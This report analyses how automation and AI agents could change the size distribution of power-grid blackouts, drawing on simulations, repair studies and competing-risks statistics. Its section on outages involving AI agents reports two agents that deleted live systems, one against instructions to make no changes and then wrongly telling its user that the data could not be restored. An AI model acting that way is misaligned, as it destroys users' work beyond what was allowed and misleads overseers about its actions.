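| Speed | AI companies get more turns | Scores rose and stayed stable |
| Reliability | AI companies are half as likely to lose communications | Scores rose and stayed stable |
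| Better choices | AI companies more often pick the best-paying option | Scores rose and stayed stable |

Companies with more options occasionally chose a bad one far from their current level. The next company to move often could not compensate, and the grid settled at a score of about −4.5 million, when the best possible score was near zero. With only one or three AI companies of each type, the average final score was about −15,000. When the AI companies could also take only small steps, the score settled near −970,000, which avoided the worst outcome but lost most of the gain.

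The harm came from the size of each step, not from speed. Limiting how far software can change a power station's output at once would address the harm more directly than requiring a person to approve every decision. In the stopped-growth model, a large mistake makes the initial disturbance bigger and leaves others less able to stop it.

This is weak evidence about blackouts because the model has no line failures or cascades. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier model theirs is based on. They also assumed that companies without AI consider only small changes.

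### Automatic repair

The best measurements of stopping faults faster come from companies that repair their own computer networks. *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza and colleagues, 2018) reports that Facebook's software fixed, without human help, 99.7% of problems in rack switches, each of which connects one rack of servers, but only 75% of those in core devices, which carry traffic between data centres. Repairs to rack switches had low priority, so they waited a day on average and then took about three seconds.

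*Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy et al., 2020) describes Microsoft software that predicts which servers will fail and learns which response works best, such as restarting a server or moving its customers elsewhere. Over 15 months, customers had 26% fewer interruptions than under the fixed rules the software replaced. Those rules were already automatic, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of removing people.

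Both companies measured their own systems, but the direction of the result is believable. There is strong evidence that automatic repair raises the stopping rate for common faults. It reduces the number of small incidents, much as good operators do.

The measurements are less reassuring about large outages. At Facebook, software repaired the smallest share of problems in the devices whose failure could affect the most users. A repair program can also remove too much equipment when its information is wrong, as AWS's health checks did in 2025. Such failures are rare, so they barely affect an overall success rate, just as rare failures barely affect the average scores in RTE's competitions.

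### Outages involving AI agents

Documented outages caused partly by AI agents are still few and mostly small. The best known occurred at AWS in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make a change, and that the agent had deleted and rebuilt an environment customers were using. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

In its published reply, Amazon disputed that AI was the cause and blamed user error, specifically access controls that gave an engineer broader permissions than intended. It said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, and that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one region in China. Amazon also introduced mandatory review by a second person before anyone changes live systems.

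Both accounts can be largely right. The permissions allowed the agent to delete the system, and the agent chose to do so. A person with the same permissions might have hesitated before deleting a working system, although engineers have made comparable mistakes without AI. The review Amazon added restores the chance for a person to reconsider before acting.

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to make no changes. The customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, said the agent's messages had wrongly stated that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility and said the company would automatically separate live databases from test databases. This separation keeps the live database out of the agent's reach, so protecting it does not depend on the agent following instructions.

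Both failures show that an agent can start an outage before anyone reviews its action, which removes an early chance to stop it. Neither failure spread to other companies, and they provide almost no evidence about how far a cascade would grow. As with staged rollouts, most successes go unpublished, so counting the known failures would not give a failure rate.

### People who supervise but can no longer take over

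People were nominally in charge at Knight and in both AI-agent cases. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* explains why this may offer less protection than it seems to. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the rest, which are often the hardest. Operators therefore need more skill than before, while their skills fade.

Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor a machine well. They struggle to pay attention to a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. A good automatic controller makes monitoring harder because it corrects for a developing fault until it no longer can. The operator therefore sees normal readings for most of the slow phase and takes over near its end.

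She based this argument on industrial control and laboratory research and did not measure outages. Later studies support part of it. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand mostly well, but many had trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without the usual displays. Those weaknesses resemble the loss of situational awareness in control rooms more than a loss of manual skill.

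Budzyń and colleagues (2025) made a more direct measurement at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one growth that could become cancer in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients or heavier workloads may explain some of the fall.

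If grid operators' stopping rate fell by the same proportion, about a fifth, and the software did not compensate, cascades above 3,000 MW in the worked example would become about 75% more common. No study has measured such a fall in a control room. There is moderate evidence that automation can weaken skills, but very weak evidence that this has already made blackouts larger.

Having less time to respond could matter more than a decline in operators' skills. In the worked example, an operator has about a 70% chance of stopping a cascade within 15 minutes but only 15% within 2 minutes. If a controller masks a fault until the last 2 minutes, even an operator whose skills have not declined will usually fail to stop the cascade.

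## Correcting a tail estimate when the response has changed

If software replaces operators or leaves them less time to act, a tail fitted to past blackouts still reflects the old response. An analyst can correct the fit if the record shows what ended each event. The correction is simple arithmetic, but it depends on an assumption that the analyst cannot verify from the record.

### Splitting the exponent by cause

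The standard estimate of the tail exponent uses only the *n* events above a threshold size *S*min:

*a* = *n* / Σ ln(*S*i/*S*min),

where *S*i is the size of each event. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, applied this formula, known as the Hill estimator, to the cost of outages on five US utilities' local networks. The exponents ranged from 0.73 to 1.47. The smallest sample had 271 large events, which gave an exponent of 0.73 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.82.

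The sum measures how far all the events together grew past the threshold. An event that doubled adds 0.69 to it, and one that grew tenfold adds 2.3. The exponent is therefore a number of stops per unit of growth, much as a death rate is a number of deaths per year of life. Statisticians divide death rates by cause of death, and in the stopped-growth model the exponent divides in the same way. If cause *k* ended *n*k of the events, its share is

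*a*k = *n*k / Σ ln(*S*i/*S*min).

In a hypothetical record, 100 events exceed the threshold and the sum is 80, so *a* = 100/80 = 1.25. Operators ended 40 of the events, so their share of *a* is 40/80 = 0.50. Relays, physical limits and everything else ended the other 60, so their share is 60/80 = 0.75. If the operators leave and nothing replaces them, the exponent falls to 0.75.

| Size, as a multiple of the threshold | Share of events that exceed it, with operators | Without operators | Increase |
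|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 18 | 1 in 5.6 | 3.2 times |
| 100 | 1 in 316 | 1 in 32 | 10 times |
| 1,000 | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 178 | 32 times |

The operators' share is estimated from only 40 events, so its 95% interval is about 0.35 to 0.65, and the tenfold increase could be anything from fivefold to twentyfold. Coding errors could also change these figures. If relays actually ended 10 of the 40 events, the operators' share drops to 0.375 and the increase to 5.6 times.

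### What the record cannot confirm

The split assumes that operators and other causes stop cascades independently, so the cascades that operators stopped would otherwise have had the same prospects as those of the same size that kept growing. Medical statisticians call this the problem of competing risks. When a patient dies of a heart attack, we cannot know when cancer would have killed them.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved that a model with independent causes can reproduce any competing-risks data exactly, even if the real causes are dependent, so a good fit is not evidence of independence. His illustration has two linked causes of death. With the stronger of the two links he tried, 45% of individuals would live to age 8 (in arbitrary units) if only the first cause existed, but the standard calculation gives 2%. In a cascade, survival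 means continued growth, so an estimate with an error like this would miss most of the large blackouts.

Worms and Worms (2017), in *Extreme value statistics for censored data with heavy tails under competing risks*, tested a version of the split formula on simulated data. The formula usually did worse than their own method, even when the second cause accounted for only 10% of events. But they were estimating the tail of events ended by one cause while the other still operates. An analyst who wants to know what would happen without operators needs a different quantity, so the result is weaker evidence against using the formula for that purpose.

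*A characterization of marginal distributions of (possibly dependent) lifetime variables* (Bedford and Meilijson, 1997) gives bounds that do not require independence and that apply here if size takes the place of lifetime. The lower bound is the case where every cascade that operators stopped was about to stop anyway, so the recorded tail is already correct. The upper bound is the case where all of those cascades would have grown past the size in question. In the invented record, the share of events exceeding 100 times the threshold without operators could then be anywhere from 1 in 316 to about 40%, which is too wide a range to plan with.

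The range of possible corrections narrows a great deal if we assume that blackouts without operators would also follow a power law from the threshold upward. Bedford and Meilijson's results then put the exponent between 0.75 and 1.25, so the independent estimate is the worst case and the increase at 100 times the threshold is at most tenfold. But the tail might not stay a power law without operators. If operators mostly stop the cascades most likely to grow large, the tail without them could become heavier at large sizes.

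### Other ways the correction can fail

Operators may act mainly on events that would have stopped by themselves, for example by shedding load to prepare for a failure that never comes. If 30 of the 40 events in the invented record were like this, the true increase at 100 times the threshold would be a factor of 1.8 instead of 10.

The share of events that operators ended may also change with event size. The simple split implies that they ended about 40% of both large and small events. An analyst can check this. *On Testing Dependence between Time to Failure and Cause of Failure* develops tests for whether the cause of failure depends on lifetime when some causes are missing from the data. If operators ended 35 of the 50 smaller events but only 5 of the 50 larger ones, a single exponent for each cause would be wrong. Passing the test would show that the share is steady, but not that the causes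 are independent.

Automation may change how fast cascades grow. If their growth rate doubles while the remaining causes stop cascades at the same rate per minute, the exponent falls to 0.375. Events above 100 times the threshold then become 56 times as common, rather than 10 times as common with unchanged growth. Software that runs lines closer to their limits could have a similar effect, even if it responds to faults as well as people did.

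The size of the grid sets another limit. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) fits the tail for the western grid from 260 MW upward and puts a total blackout there at about 150,000 MW. That is 577 times the threshold, so the event in the last row of the table above could not happen on that grid. The largest western blackout in the paper's data was about a fifth of that maximum, and no record shows how the distribution behaves at larger sizes.

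An analyst should also avoid turning a corrected tail into an average cost. The correction in the example lowers the exponent from above 1 to below 1, where the average depends heavily on the assumed maximum. Ahmad and Dobson capped their tails at the cost of a month-long total blackout. Even with that cap, under a power law, the standard error of the average cost of a large event was bigger than the average for four of the five utilities.

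### Data that would improve the correction

Near-miss reports would show what operators do below the threshold. Suppose the reports covered 1,000 incidents. Operators ended 300 early, other causes ended 600 early, and the remaining 100 reached the threshold. Without operators, between 100 and 400 would have reached it, or about 215 if the causes were independent and operators made up a constant third of all stops. At 215, large events would be 2.2 times as common even without a change in the exponent. With the change in the exponent as well, events at 100 times the threshold would be about 22 times as common.

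If people can act only in the slow phase, the exponent would need little correction, and near-miss reports would supply nearly all the useful information. Some partial reports already exist. Hines and colleagues removed 102 voltage reductions and voluntary cuts in demand from their data before fitting a tail. Removing these entries was right for a study of blackouts, but a study of interventions would need them.

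With minute-by-minute logs, an analyst could estimate the stopping rates separately from the growth rate. If the 100 events in the invented record spent a total of 1,000 minutes growing past the threshold, then operators stopped events at a rate of 0.04 per minute, other causes stopped them at 0.06 per minute, and the events grew at 0.08 per minute. The analyst could then change the growth rate without changing the stopping rates, which is not possible with event sizes alone.

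Official counterfactual studies could test independence directly. Investigators would choose operator-ended events at random, rather than picking the most dramatic ones, and simulate each without the operators' action. If the split is right, half of the simulated cascades should grow to more than 2.5 times the size at which operators stopped them, and about 1 in 32 should grow more than a hundredfold. If most of the simulated cascades stop almost immediately after that point, the correction is too large.

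Recording the conditions in the control room might also help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) shows that, for some common types of model, data on the circumstances of each case can overcome the problem Tsiatis described. For blackouts, these data could include the load on the grid, the weather, and whether the alarms were working. An alarm failure is especially informative because it weakens the human response without directly changing the flows on the lines.

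Where such data do not exist, experts can still give estimates. Bell et al. (2020), in *Elicitation of Structured Expert Judgement*, describe a formal way of combining expert opinions on the probability of a major grid failure, which is too rare and complicated to model easily. They mention the judgement of key control-room staff as one reason events differ. The method could give a range for the operators' share, although the experts would rely on the same few well-documented blackouts.

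### What regulators would have to collect

To make the split possible, regulators would need a few additions to each final report:

- one identifier for the whole event, shared by every company that reports on it;
- the time and size of the outage when each intervention took effect, and when growth stopped;
- what stopped the growth, with separate codes for operators, automatic load shedding, separation of the grid, and the failure of everything within reach;
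- whether alarms, displays and telephones were working;
- incidents that crossed a fixed warning limit but disconnected nobody.

Most events would be easy to code, but some would have more than one cause. In Texas in 2021, operators ordered the cuts, but relays also disconnected a small amount of demand. Regulators would need a rule for such cases, and two people should code each event separately so that analysts can see how often the two disagree. Utilities might also need some legal protection, because an honest account of a slow response could be used against them.

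Coders would sometimes have to enter "unknown". If they did so for 20 of the 100 events in the invented record, and operators ended 40 of the rest, operators could have ended anywhere from 40 to 60 events in total. The increase at 100 times the threshold would then be between 10-fold and 32-fold. *Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data* (Bakoyannis, Zhang and Yiannoutsos, 2020) provides methods for estimating risks when some causes are missing, but no method can fully correct the estimate if coders mark the hardest cases "unknown".

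A small team could investigate every large blackout in North America, since Hines and colleagues counted only about 12 a year of 300 MW or more. Rereading old reports would recover much less information, because Hines and colleagues found that most lacked the detail needed to tell how far a blackout had cascaded. There could be far more near misses, so regulators might have to investigate only a random sample of them.

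### Uses of an uncorrected tail

An uncorrected tail still describes how often blackouts of each size happened on grids as they were operated at the time. It can also support forecasts for a grid whose staffing, equipment and loading stay roughly the same. For example, Hines and colleagues extrapolated from their fit that North America would have a 186,000 MW blackout once a century, three times the size of the 2003 blackout. They assumed that blackout risk would stay constant, so their estimate would not apply to a grid without operators.

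The old tail is also a baseline for detecting change, but waiting for the largest blackouts takes too long. In *How Many Occurrences of Rare Blackout Events Are Needed*, Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2013) calculate that estimating the probability of a rare event to within a factor of 2 with 95% confidence requires 11 occurrences. Carreras and colleagues estimate that blackouts above 10,000 MW occur in the western grid once every 11 years on average, so 11 of them would take about 120 years.

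Comparing exponents is faster because it uses every event in the tail. Carreras and colleagues' North American tail has 123 events in 22 years, or 5.6 a year. The next table assumes that rate, an old record of 100 events with an exponent of 1.25, and a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

| New exponent | Increase in events above 100 times the threshold | New events needed | Years of new data |
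|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 10 times | 43 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 5 times | 267 | 48 |
| 1.00 | 3.2 times | No number is enough | Never |

In the last row, the exponent estimated from the old record is too uncertain for the test to reliably detect a fall to 1.00, however much new data accumulates. The largest blackouts could therefore become three times as common, and the test would probably not detect the change.

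A change in frequency alone can be quicker to detect. By the same standard, a doubling of tail events would show up in about 2 years and a 50% rise in about 9. It is harder to work out why the frequency changed. Carreras and colleagues' fit for all recorded North American blackouts allows the rate to drift between about 11 and 66 a year, with no change in who was in control.

Records of wars have the same statistical problem. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) found that large wars began about once every 6 years from 1823 to 1939 and once every 13 years from 1940 to 2003. War sizes have such a heavy tail that the calmer pattern would have to last about another century before it clearly differed from chance.

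Grid companies can get an earlier warning from line failures, which are much more common than blackouts. Carreras and colleagues note that one year of outage data from a large utility is enough to estimate how many further failures each failure causes on average. A rise in that number could prompt an investigation years before blackout sizes changed noticeably, though it would not show whether people or software were responsible.
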